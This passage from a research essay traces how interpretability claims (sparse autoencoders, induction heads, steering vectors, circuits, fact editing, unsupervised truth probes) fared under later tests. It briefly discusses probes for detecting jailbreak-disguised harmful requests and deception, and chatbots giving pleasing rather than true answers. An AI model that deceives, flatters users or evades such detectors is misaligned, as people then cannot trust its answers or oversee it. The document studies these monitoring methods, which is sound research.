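The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With rates of 0.8 and 0.6, *n* is 81.2, so each group needs 82 claims.

This assumes that the claims are independent, but one bug can invalidate every claim in a paper. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* corrects for the same problem among students taught together by multiplying the required sample by 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of claims per paper in our case and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Joshi and colleagues' sample had 3.7 claims per paper. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for interpretability, but most values in other research fall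 between 0 and 0.2. At 0.2 the multiplier is 1 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.54, which raises the required sample to about 126 claims per group.

| Survival rates | Independent claims per group | Claims per group with ρ = 0.2 | Papers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 39 | 60 | about 16 |
| 80% and 60% | 82 | 126 | about 34 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 | 452 | about 122 |

Untested claims don't count towards these totals. If later researchers had tested only one claim in four, a coder would need to start with about 500 claims per group to end up with 126 tested ones. Joshi and colleagues' 186 claims would make two groups of 93, which is too few even if someone had tested them all.

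Comparing confident and tentative claims within the same post would require fewer claims than comparing them across posts, because a bug or an odd choice of model would tend to affect both kinds alike. But this would work only for authors who grade their claims separately, as Peli and Alex did for their maze agent.

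## What became of claims first published in forum and lab posts?

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early post on SAEs, made one claim plainly and another with heavy caution, so the two can be compared within a single text. Two other teams soon built on the method it described. Its claims, and those in the lab posts and papers that followed, have had far more attention than most. Such famous cases can show whether an author's stated doubts were about what later went wrong, but not how often forum claims fail.

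### The 2022 interim report

Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun published the report in December 2022, while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. They wanted to recover features from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

The team started with artificial data so that they would know the true features. They chose random directions as the features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and made each data point by adding a few of them together. They then trained an SAE to reconstruct the data, with a penalty on the activity of its dictionary entries. To their slight surprise, the learned entries closely matched the true features across an almost tenfold range of penalties and for dictionaries between one and eight times the right size. They stated the result plainly, with the qualifier "at least in toy data".

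The second claim was about a small language model. In the artificial data, some dictionary entries became permanently inactive, or "dead", when the dictionary was much larger than the true number of features. In the language model, no entries died even in the largest dictionary. This suggested that a model with 256 dimensions held more than 100,000 features, or about 390 per dimension. The team called this "very weak, tentative evidence" and told readers to take the plot behind it with "a very heavy pinch of salt". They also listed seven possible reasons why the language model's results differed so much from the artificial ones, including experimental error, such as not training the SAEs for long enough.

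The first claim held up well. By June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* had replicated the result on artificial data and reported that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had done the same.

The second claim soon lost its support. In April 2023, the original team reported that SAEs trained on a much smaller language model gave plots far more like the artificial ones. They now suspected that they had severely undertrained the SAEs in the first report. They "very, very tentatively" estimated that one layer of the smaller model had 512 to 1,024 features, or 32 to 64 for each of its 16 dimensions. The two models are too different to compare this estimate directly with the earlier one, but there was no longer much reason to believe the earlier one.

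The team put its strongest warning on the claim that failed, and its list of seven reasons included the likely cause. But the team didn't say which reason was most likely, and it left out a separate mistake. In a later review of the post on LessWrong, Sharkey wrote that it had been "pretty silly" to divide the penalty by the number of dictionary entries, which made good settings harder to find.

Sharkey also regretted giving a specific number of features. He had the impression that many people read too much into the number despite all the qualifications, and thought it might have been better to leave it out. He was reasonably happy with the post overall and guessed that it had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. He thought this partly justified Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, scrappy results.

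The team had also listed a limitation that became important years later: its artificial data contained very little superposition, with only two features per dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised this to 32 by putting 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. They tested four newer SAE designs, giving each a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance in the data, so reconstruction quality alone would have suggested that they were working.

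### Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 papers

After exploring several ways to deal with superposition, Anthropic's team settled on SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and credited Sharkey's group with focusing on them earlier. They studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and rewrote the neurons' activity as 4,096 features, including some for DNA sequences and Arabic script. An evaluator who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Many features also reappeared in a second model trained from a different random start. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

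Anthropic's team was confident about these results. Nanda, who was not at Anthropic, trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model and wrote that the core results seemed to replicate. However, more than half of his features were hardly ever active, and almost all of these responded to the same direction in the model's activations, which he couldn't interpret.

Bricken and colleagues were less sure about what the features were. They took no position on whether networks are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. They wrote that they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent, because they had no good systematic way to tell whether an SAE had found high-quality features. They were "quite hopeful" about larger models, but warned that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters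 and might cost more to train than the model itself.

Anthropic's announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* on LessWrong was bolder, ending with the claim that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". The announcement did not mention that the team had no reliable test of a good feature, which is a scientific problem. The claim is also hard to score. It was right if it meant that scale was the next obstacle, which the team overcame in about eight months, but later work contradicts it if it meant that the scientific problems were mostly solved.

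Templeton and colleagues reported in May 2024 that the method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest SAE had about 34 million dictionary entries, but roughly 65% were dead, leaving about 12 million in use. The abstract uses the verb "demonstrate" for the main result, that SAEs can extract interpretable features from such a model. It also mentions two of the paper's listed limitations, the missing features and the lack of a rigorous way to evaluate an SAE.

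Critics soon questioned the names of the features. The LessWrong user Robert_AIZI, in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was usually active on text that had nothing to do with the bridge. He thought that naming it after the examples that activated it most strongly gave readers a false sense of security. Stephen Casper complained in *EIS XIII* (2024) that the method seemed prone to known illusions, and said that peer review would normally deal with such problems.

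Some evidence already suggested that SAEs could miss features. *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of LessWrong posts, lists a March 2024 report by Robert_AIZI on a network trained to play Othello. The state of the board is known at every move, so he could check the SAE's features against it, and he found only 9 of 180 board-state features.

### A better way to make GPT-2 angry

SAEs would be more convincing if they helped people do something useful, such as control a model's behaviour. Conmy and Nanda made an early attempt at this in an April 2024 snippet, using GPT-2 XL and two steering vectors that other researchers had published the year before. One vector was the difference between the model's activations on the words "Anger" and "Calm". Adding it while the model continued the prompt "I think you're" made the continuation angrier.

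When Conmy and Nanda ran an SAE on the model's activations for "Anger", the most active feature was clearly about anger. Steering with that feature alone produced more angry continuations than the whole steering vector did, for the same loss in the model's general ability to predict text. The angriest continuations required a little over 30 times the feature's normal strength.

The other vector was meant to make the model talk about weddings. A vector built from the features that looked relevant did much worse than the original, but removing two irrelevant features from the original improved it. Those two features came from spaces added to make the prompts the same length.

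Conmy and Nanda called their results tentative, and warned that the SAE was probably not very good and that their measure of success might be limited. But they were excited because the results suggested that SAEs were finding parts of the model that affect its behaviour, rather than "just finding clusters in the data".

A year later, one of the DeepMind researchers compared SAEs to clustering algorithms. He still found them useful for partly understanding a model's activity, but no longer expected them to find the model's "true representational directions". The team had also noticed that SAEs tended to succeed in narrow settings with simple concepts. Their two examples from 2024 fit this pattern, since anger is a simple concept with its own feature and constant talk about weddings is not. The wedding result was therefore a better guide to later findings than the word "tentative", which applied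 to both examples.

### DeepMind's negative results

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind then tried SAEs on a task that people outside interpretability care about, detecting when a user of the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B was asking for something harmful. They wanted to detect these requests even if the user had disguised them with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safety training.

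They compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use all of the model's activity in a layer, with a sparse probe, which could use only one to about 50 SAE features. They trained both detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. The test set also included jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

The researchers expected the linear probe to do at least as well as the sparse probe on data like the training set, but thought the sparse probe might do better on the new data. They reasoned that harmful intent should be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence. A probe limited to a few features would have to use those concepts, while a linear probe could pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

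The results were the opposite. Both kinds of probe were almost perfect on data like the training set. On the new data, the linear probe stayed close to perfect, but the sparse probe got worse. With five or more features, the sparse probe came close, but a small gap usually remained.

The comparison may understate how useful SAEs were. While working on an early version, the team noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests was active on question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data. They thought they might have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

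Other groups had mostly similar results. Smith and colleagues cite a parallel study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared the methods on many datasets and found that SAE probes rarely performed best, and did so mainly when many labels were wrong. Apollo Research found that linear probes were better at detecting deception, but a group at Anthropic reported that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

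Marks objected that the experiment tested a theory about classifiers, not the quality of SAEs. He suggested a fairer test, in which a person looks at the features and chooses which ones a probe may use. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this objection, writing in the post that they were now "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. One of them replied to Marks that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs, because it implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

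The experiment is good evidence that these SAEs were a poor tool for this task, but weaker evidence about whether they had correctly described what was inside Gemma. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a network probably had "a big update to make". A LessWrong moderator chose the post for the site's curated list partly because the team seemed "pretty well-calibrated" about how far to change its mind, though nobody had scored the team's calibration.

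### Where SAEs stand in 2026

Korznikov and colleagues studied how to tell a good set of features from a bad one, a problem Anthropic's papers had left open. Besides working with artificial data, they trained SAEs on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. For comparison, they trained other SAEs with an important part fixed at random values or kept close to them. If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, the normal SAEs should score much better than the comparison SAEs.

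| Test | Normal SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a language model can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores show that the tests are weak, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing. The partly random SAEs also learned a good deal. In the version that came closest to normal SAEs on the first two tests, each feature's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. Even so, a high score on any of these tests is now poor evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses.

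Researchers still disagree about what SAEs are good for. AxBench, a steering benchmark, found that simple methods beat SAEs, and a later paper reported in response that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. An adviser to two of AxBench's authors responded with a song, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), with one verse mocking SAEs and another mocking a rival approach. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga writes that SAEs "kind of work now", although they didn't help at all in the author's own research.

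With the five outcome codes, the main claims in this history come out as follows:

| Claim | Confidence at the time | Code |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs recover the true features in artificial data (2022) | Stated plainly | Upheld, flagged |
| A small language model has over 100,000 features (2022) | "Very weak, tentative evidence" | Reinterpreted |
| SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons (2023) | Stated plainly | Upheld |
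| SAEs extract interpretable features from large models (2024) | "Demonstrate" | Upheld, flagged |
| One SAE feature beats the existing anger vector (2024) | "Tentative" | Untested |
| Sparse SAE probes generalise worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent (2025) | Stated plainly for this task | Untested |

Two codes are flagged because the evidence is mixed. Korznikov and colleagues got poor results on harder artificial data, but they didn't run the simple 2022 design on it. Their other experiment makes it less impressive that an SAE's features are interpretable, but it doesn't refute the claim that they are. The last two claims are coded as untested because there is no known attempt to repeat either experiment. The parallel studies support DeepMind's negative result, but they are not later tests of it.

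The only one of the four tested claims that carried a strong warning was also the only one that failed. The two claims from 2022 are the most informative, because the same people made both in the same post and were more confident in the one that survived. But this is only one pair, and anyone who picks examples now already knows how they turned out.

### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence by model size, and gave the lowest grade to the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Later studies have supported a more modest role. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disabled a small share of the induction heads in Llama 3 8B and another large model, and performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to close to random guessing.

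Yin and Steinhardt found that learning from a few examples depends more on "function vector" heads than on induction heads. Function vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate. Many of them started out as induction heads earlier in training, so induction heads may matter partly because they can develop into function vector heads.

These experiments support the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models. They narrow the claim that induction heads account for most of it, provided that learning from a few examples is a fair test. They do not test that claim on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, which was improvement over the course of a long text. Either way, the remaining doubt is about a claim for which the team had said its evidence was weakest.

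### How a small network adds

In August 2022, Nanda and Tom Lieberum published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on the Alignment Forum. They had trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock.

The researchers found that the network places each number at an angle around a circle. It then combines the two angles using trigonometric identities, such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, and chooses the answer whose angle best matches the sum. It does this on several circles at once, going round each at a different rate, so that only the right answer matches well on all of them. In a conference paper based on the post, the researchers said they had "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm.

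*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) confirmed that some networks used this method, which it called the Clock. Others used a different one, the Pizza, which averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned.

The explanation therefore still holds for the networks that Nanda and Lieberum studied, but it has to be narrowed if it is read as an account of how small networks in general do this kind of addition. The word "fully" doesn't show which reading was meant, because it describes how completely the researchers understood their own networks. Lan and colleagues open their paper with a dispute about a similar generalization, from this kind of addition to a wider family of operations.

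### Steering vectors

The anger and wedding vectors came from *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, a 2023 LessWrong post by Turner and colleagues. They found that such vectors could change the tone or topic of the model's writing without extra training.

This claim held up for GPT-2 XL itself. Conmy and Nanda used the published vectors as their baseline, and the vectors did steer the model, though one SAE feature did better for anger. One weakness they found is that a vector made from a single pair of prompts picks up every difference between the two, including irrelevant ones such as extra spaces.

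*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) examines the broader claim that such vectors give reliable control. The researchers built each vector from many pairs of examples, which should cancel out some accidental differences. The effect still varied greatly between inputs, and on some inputs the vector pushed the model in the opposite of the intended direction. Vectors often still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but for several behaviours the vectors failed.

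The broader claim is therefore narrowed. The 2023 post named one model in its title, so readers had fair warning that the result might not apply to others. But the title gave them no reason to expect that, even within a single model, a vector could work on one input and have the opposite effect on another.

### Introspection in Claude

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude can notice changes to its own internal activity. He added the direction that corresponds to a concept, such as love or text in capital letters, to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". To pass, Claude had to say that it noticed something, name the concept correctly, do so before writing anything that could give the answer away, and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, passing about 20% of the time at the best settings.

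Lindsey discussed whether the result would extend to other models but left the question open. His data fit at least three explanations: the ability might appear in any large model further trained as an assistant, depend on how Anthropic does that training, or be specific to the most capable Claude models.

In 2026, an independent researcher tested the first explanation on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the closest match to Opus with public weights. He expected a weaker effect but still some successes. He injected two of Lindsey's concepts at five strengths, using two versions of the prompt, for 400 trials in all. Llama passed none of them, and it never reported an injected thought in the 80 trials without an injection.

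With weak injections, Llama wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept. With strong ones, it named the concept in the middle of nonsense, for example by repeating "caps" over and over. In more trials at intermediate strengths and at three other layers, no setting produced coherent writing that named the concept.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain Llama's failures. If Llama had matched Opus's 20% with even one combination of concept, strength and prompt, the chance of all 20 trials of that combination failing would have been only about 1% (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). The setup is a bigger concern. To save money, the researcher ran Llama at reduced numerical precision, which might have disturbed the activity he was trying to change. He also tried only two concepts, and his software for injecting them may have differed from Anthropic's.

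Lederman and Mahowald had some success with other large open models, which detected that something was wrong but couldn't identify the concept. Another group found signs of an injected concept inside a Qwen model, but the signs faded before they reached its output. A model may therefore have part of the ability and still fail Lindsey's test.

Lindsey's claim about Claude remains untested, because outsiders can't inject concepts into Opus. He never claimed that large assistant models in general can introspect in this way, though that broader claim would count as narrowed. He had said exactly where he was unsure, which gave the other researcher a specific experiment to run.

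## What became of claims first published in peer-reviewed papers?

In 2023, the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted a paper that explained how a certain small network works. In 2024, it accepted another that explained the same kind of network differently. Later researchers concluded that both teams had made real observations but that neither had found the whole mechanism.

### Two explanations of one network

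Both teams trained networks to combine shuffles of five cards. There are 120 such shuffles, and doing one and then another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. The network receives two shuffles, *a* and *b*, and has to pick the single shuffle, *ab*, that has the same effect as doing both. The task in Nanda and Lieberum's forum post, addition on a 113-hour clock, involves another group.

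Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network does this with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ to every shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In their account, the network goes through three steps:

1. It looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies ρ(*ab*) by the matrix that undoes *c*, and adds up the diagonal entries of the result.

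If *c* is the right answer, the matrices in step 3 cancel and leave the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum, so the right answer gets the highest score. On a clock, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between *c* and the right answer. The method from the forum post is therefore a special case.

The evidence looked strong. In the network the researchers studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. The network's lookup tables used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly as many as those two representations need. When they removed the larger of the two matrix products from the network's activity, its error rose above the level of random guessing.

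Step 2 was the weak point. In most of the neurons, the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance. A neuron in this network can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero, and the researchers explained how such neurons could multiply in only the simplest case, 1×1 matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues wrote in their abstract that networks "consistently learn this algorithm" and that they could "completely characterize the family of circuits and features". The main text has no limitations section. In their closing discussion, they conceded that they had not tried larger models or practical tasks, a limitation unrelated to the gap in step 2.

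Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the 1×1 case. They concluded that the network uses cosets. In the simplest cases, a coset is the set of all shuffles that move a card from one given position to another.

Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position 1. One shuffle moves that card to some position, and the other moves a card from some position to position 1. The combined shuffle makes this move only if those two positions are the same. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from one shuffle, depending on the position, and the other shuffle uses the same numbers with their signs reversed. The total is zero when the positions match, and any other total rules out every answer that moves the card from position 5 to position 1. Twenty-five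 tests like this, one for each pair of positions, are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

Stander and colleagues supported this with experiments on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both numbers left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one cut it to zero. They also changed the neurons' rule so that a negative total became positive instead of zero. Accuracy stayed perfect and the error fell, which the matrix account doesn't predict but is expected if all that matters is whether the total is zero.

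They too wrote in their abstract that they had "completely" reverse-engineered the networks. Elsewhere they were more cautious, and urged researchers to treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until someone has tested it thoroughly.

### What later work concluded

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the matrices in the network's representations permute a small, fixed set of vectors, a structure that both teams had missed. In the most common case, the matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors just as the shuffles rearrange five cards. A single neuron's weights fit this description if and only if they fit both of the earlier ones.

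This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one representation more often than another, although both use 4×4 matrices. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the smallest set of vectors has five members for the more common representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it takes 25 neurons in the first case and 100 in the second.

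To test the explanations, they turned them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A good explanation should allow a high guarantee. They ran the programs on 100 networks:

| Explanation | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cosets | 0% for every network |
| Sets of vectors | At least 95% for 45 networks, and 0% for about half |

Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, because it leaves step 2 as a black box. A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, since they had to make pessimistic assumptions wherever the original explanation was vague. They claim to understand only about half of their own networks.

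They also repeated Stander's experiments on a network they knew did not fit the coset explanation, and the results went in the same direction. A wrong explanation can therefore pass these tests, which Stander's team had called rigorous.

Later authors disagree about who was right. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, say the matrix account's claim to universality was refuted. Lan and colleagues call both papers partially correct, and Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, credit Wu's team with unifying them.

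He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved part of the matrix account for a simplified network in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. The network's neurons square their inputs, and it trains on every possible pair. Each neuron almost certainly settles on a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The proof does not establish Chughtai and colleagues' version of step 2.

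Under the five outcome codes, both claims count as reinterpreted, because the sets of vectors explain the same measurements better. The word "completely" was the overstatement in both abstracts.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 uses for indirect object identification. In this task, the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" after both names have appeared. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, got 79.7% of such sentences right in the experiments for *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

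In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their explanation used 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to suppress "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

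The team judged the circuit on whether it performs like the whole model (faithfulness), includes every part that matters (completeness), and leaves out parts that don't (minimality). In the abstract, they wrote that the results supported their explanation but also pointed to "remaining gaps in our understanding".

To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate the rest of the model, meaning that they replace its activity with something uninformative, and see how well the circuit does alone. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the model's average preference for the right name. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores can change a great deal with seemingly trivial changes to the ablation. (Chughtai was also the first author of the matrix account.)

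The choice of replacement values changes what the circuit has to do. If researchers replace the other heads' activity with its average over many sentences of the same form, those heads still supply the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to determine which name. If researchers use zeros instead, the circuit may also have to determine that a name is needed. A score of 87% therefore depends on the test method as well as the circuit.

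This weakens the number more than the explanation. No rival account of the 26 heads has replaced the original, and Wang and colleagues claimed only to explain one task in one model. The claim is best coded as upheld, with a flag. Wang and colleagues had warned of a related problem, that the circuit might be missing parts, but Miller and colleagues were worried about the measuring method.

### Locating facts and editing them

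Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, claimed to have found where language models store facts. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs of the model:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and answers "Seattle".
2. The researchers add random noise to the model's activity for the words "Space Needle", and it usually gets the answer wrong.
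3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the original activity at one position in one layer, and check how far the right answer recovers.

Restoring middle-layer activity at the last word of the subject helped most. The researchers then edited the weights of a single middle layer to change one fact at a time, such as which city the Space Needle is in. The edits worked well, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. In the abstract, they reported evidence that factual associations correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations".

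"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" mostly listed limitations of its editing method. The method changed only one fact at a time and only in one direction, so a model taught that the Space Needle was in a different city would not necessarily name it when asked about that city's landmarks. The paper did not raise the possibility that edits would work just as well in places where causal tracing had found nothing.

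In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows which layer of a model to edit to change a fact. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the model's layers and then edited different layers in turn. The strength of the tracing effect in a layer did not usefully predict whether an edit there would succeed. The choice of layer predicted success much better, whatever the fact.

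They also tried several variants of the editing task. Tracing helped predict editing success in only one, where the model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a setup almost identical to causal tracing. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation in success than the choice of layer did.

A successful edit is no longer good evidence of where a fact was stored. Meng and colleagues had relied on that evidence, so their claim counts as reinterpreted. The facts may still be stored where they said. For example, an edit to a later layer might override a fact that the model has already retrieved.

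### A search for what a model knows

A chatbot may give an answer that people like instead of a true one. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to get around this by reading the truth directly from a model's internal activations, without using any labeled answers.

They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true. If *p*₊ is the probability for "yes" and *p*₋ the probability for "no", training minimises:

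[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term stops the probe from outputting 50% every time. Burns and colleagues hoped truth would be easier to find than anything else that met both conditions.

In "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly, across six models and ten sets of questions. The abstract says the method "can recover diverse knowledge" but calls the work an initial step. The paper also says that the method had not been tested on models that were actively lying, and that it might need changes to ensure it found the truth and not just what a model says.

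Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that many other features meet the two conditions just as well. In one experiment, they added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to questions about whether a film review was positive. Suppose a probe outputs "yes" for every question with "banana" and "no" for every question with "shed". Then *p*₊ is 1 and *p*₋ is 0 for the "banana" questions, and the values are swapped for the "shed" questions. Both terms are zero each time, so this probe gets a perfect training score while learning nothing about the reviews. The real probes they trained on these questions mostly learned to tell the two words apart. In another experiment, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tended to track her opinion.

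The claim has been reinterpreted. The original accuracy figures stand, but a better explanation for them is that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent, which in the original questions was often the right answer.

Both teams also wrote about this work on forums, where they said more about their doubts. In a companion post, Burns discussed whether such a method might find what a human would believe instead of what the model knows. He expected a model to contain only a few features that behave like truth, few enough to check each one. The proof showed that the two conditions alone don't narrow the candidates to a few.

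In their post, Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% sure that Burns's method would not be directly helpful for aligning AI, and about 70% sure of the same for the wider family of methods that rely on consistency. The abstract of their paper gives no probabilities. It states flatly that existing methods "do not discover knowledge", and presents as a hypothesis that future ones will have similar problems. Someone who read only the abstract could tell that the first claim was firmer, but not by how much.

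### Steering with SAEs, and a reply

*AxBench* (2025) tests how well a method can steer a language model to bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. Simple methods beat SAEs, a result the paper's title states without a hedge, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. This challenged the hopes that had followed Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, although earlier studies had already found that steering with SAEs could damage a model's other abilities.

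A second language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The benchmark combines the scores with a harmonic mean, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. For example, if the concept is baseball, a fluent answer that never mentions baseball gets zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the benchmark's SAE feature labels, written by a language model, were poor. If a feature labelled "baseball" responds to sports statistics, steering with it will fail even if the feature is useful. Instead of relying on labels, they looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag, using 11 Stack Exchange forums on subjects from cooking to law. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a steering strength for each feature separately.

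With these features, SAEs did about as well on several forums as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that was one of the benchmark's stronger baselines, but they still did worse than prompting. Some of the gain came from simpler labels, since prompting scores also rose. But the selected features steered better than random ones even with their old labels, so the choice of features mattered too.

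The reply's title makes a stronger claim than its abstract. Jørgensen and Hansen write in the title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but in the abstract they describe a "partial rebuttal" and performance "close to on par" with LoRA. Their method also needs posts that people have already tagged, so it gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, their ability to find concepts nobody thought to look for.

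The two results are compatible, because Jørgensen and Hansen also got low scores, much like those in *AxBench*, when they tested randomly chosen features with the original labels. The benchmark's claim still holds for typical features with automatic labels, and prompting still outperforms every kind of SAE feature tried so far, but not every baseline outperforms carefully chosen features.

### Posts and papers side by side

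The table compares these six claims with the tested claims from forum and lab posts. It leaves out three claims, all from posts, that nobody has properly tested: the anger feature, the SAE probes for harmful requests, and introspection in Claude.

| Claim | First published as | Confidence at the time | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs recover the true features in artificial data (2022) | Forum post | Stated plainly | Upheld, flagged |
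| A small language model has over 100,000 features (2022) | Forum post | "Very weak, tentative evidence" | Reinterpreted |
| A small network adds by combining angles on circles (2022) | Forum post | "Fully" reverse-engineered, in the later paper | Upheld, flagged |
| Induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models (2022) | Lab post | "Preliminary and indirect evidence" | Narrowed |
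| Adding a vector changes the tone or topic of GPT-2 XL's writing (2023) | Forum post | Stated plainly | Upheld |
| SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons (2023) | Lab post | Stated plainly | Upheld |
| SAEs extract interpretable features from large models (2024) | Lab post | "Demonstrate" | Upheld, flagged |
| Middle layers store facts, and researchers can edit them there (2022) | Paper | Stated plainly | Reinterpreted |
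| 26 heads explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name (2022) | Paper | Supported, with "remaining gaps" | Upheld, flagged |
| A probe can find a model's knowledge without labels (2022) | Paper | "Can recover", but an initial step | Reinterpreted |
| Networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices (2023) | Paper | "Completely characterize" | Reinterpreted |
| Networks combine shuffles by using cosets (2023) | Paper | "Completely reverse engineer" | Reinterpreted |
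| Simple baselines beat SAEs at steering (2025) | Paper | Stated plainly, in the title | Narrowed |

One of the six claims from papers is upheld, compared with five of the seven from posts. These figures are not survival rates and don't show that posts are more reliable, because every case was included for being famous, and most of the papers are famous partly because someone published a prominent challenge to them. A paper whose main result held up without dispute was unlikely to be included, and a forum post that was forgotten without a reply had no chance.

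The wording is slightly more informative. Two claims from posts failed or shrank, and both had carried strong warnings. Among the papers, only Wang and colleagues used their abstract to admit gaps, and theirs is the only claim coded as upheld. But a reader who didn't know the outcomes might have chosen different phrases from the same abstracts.

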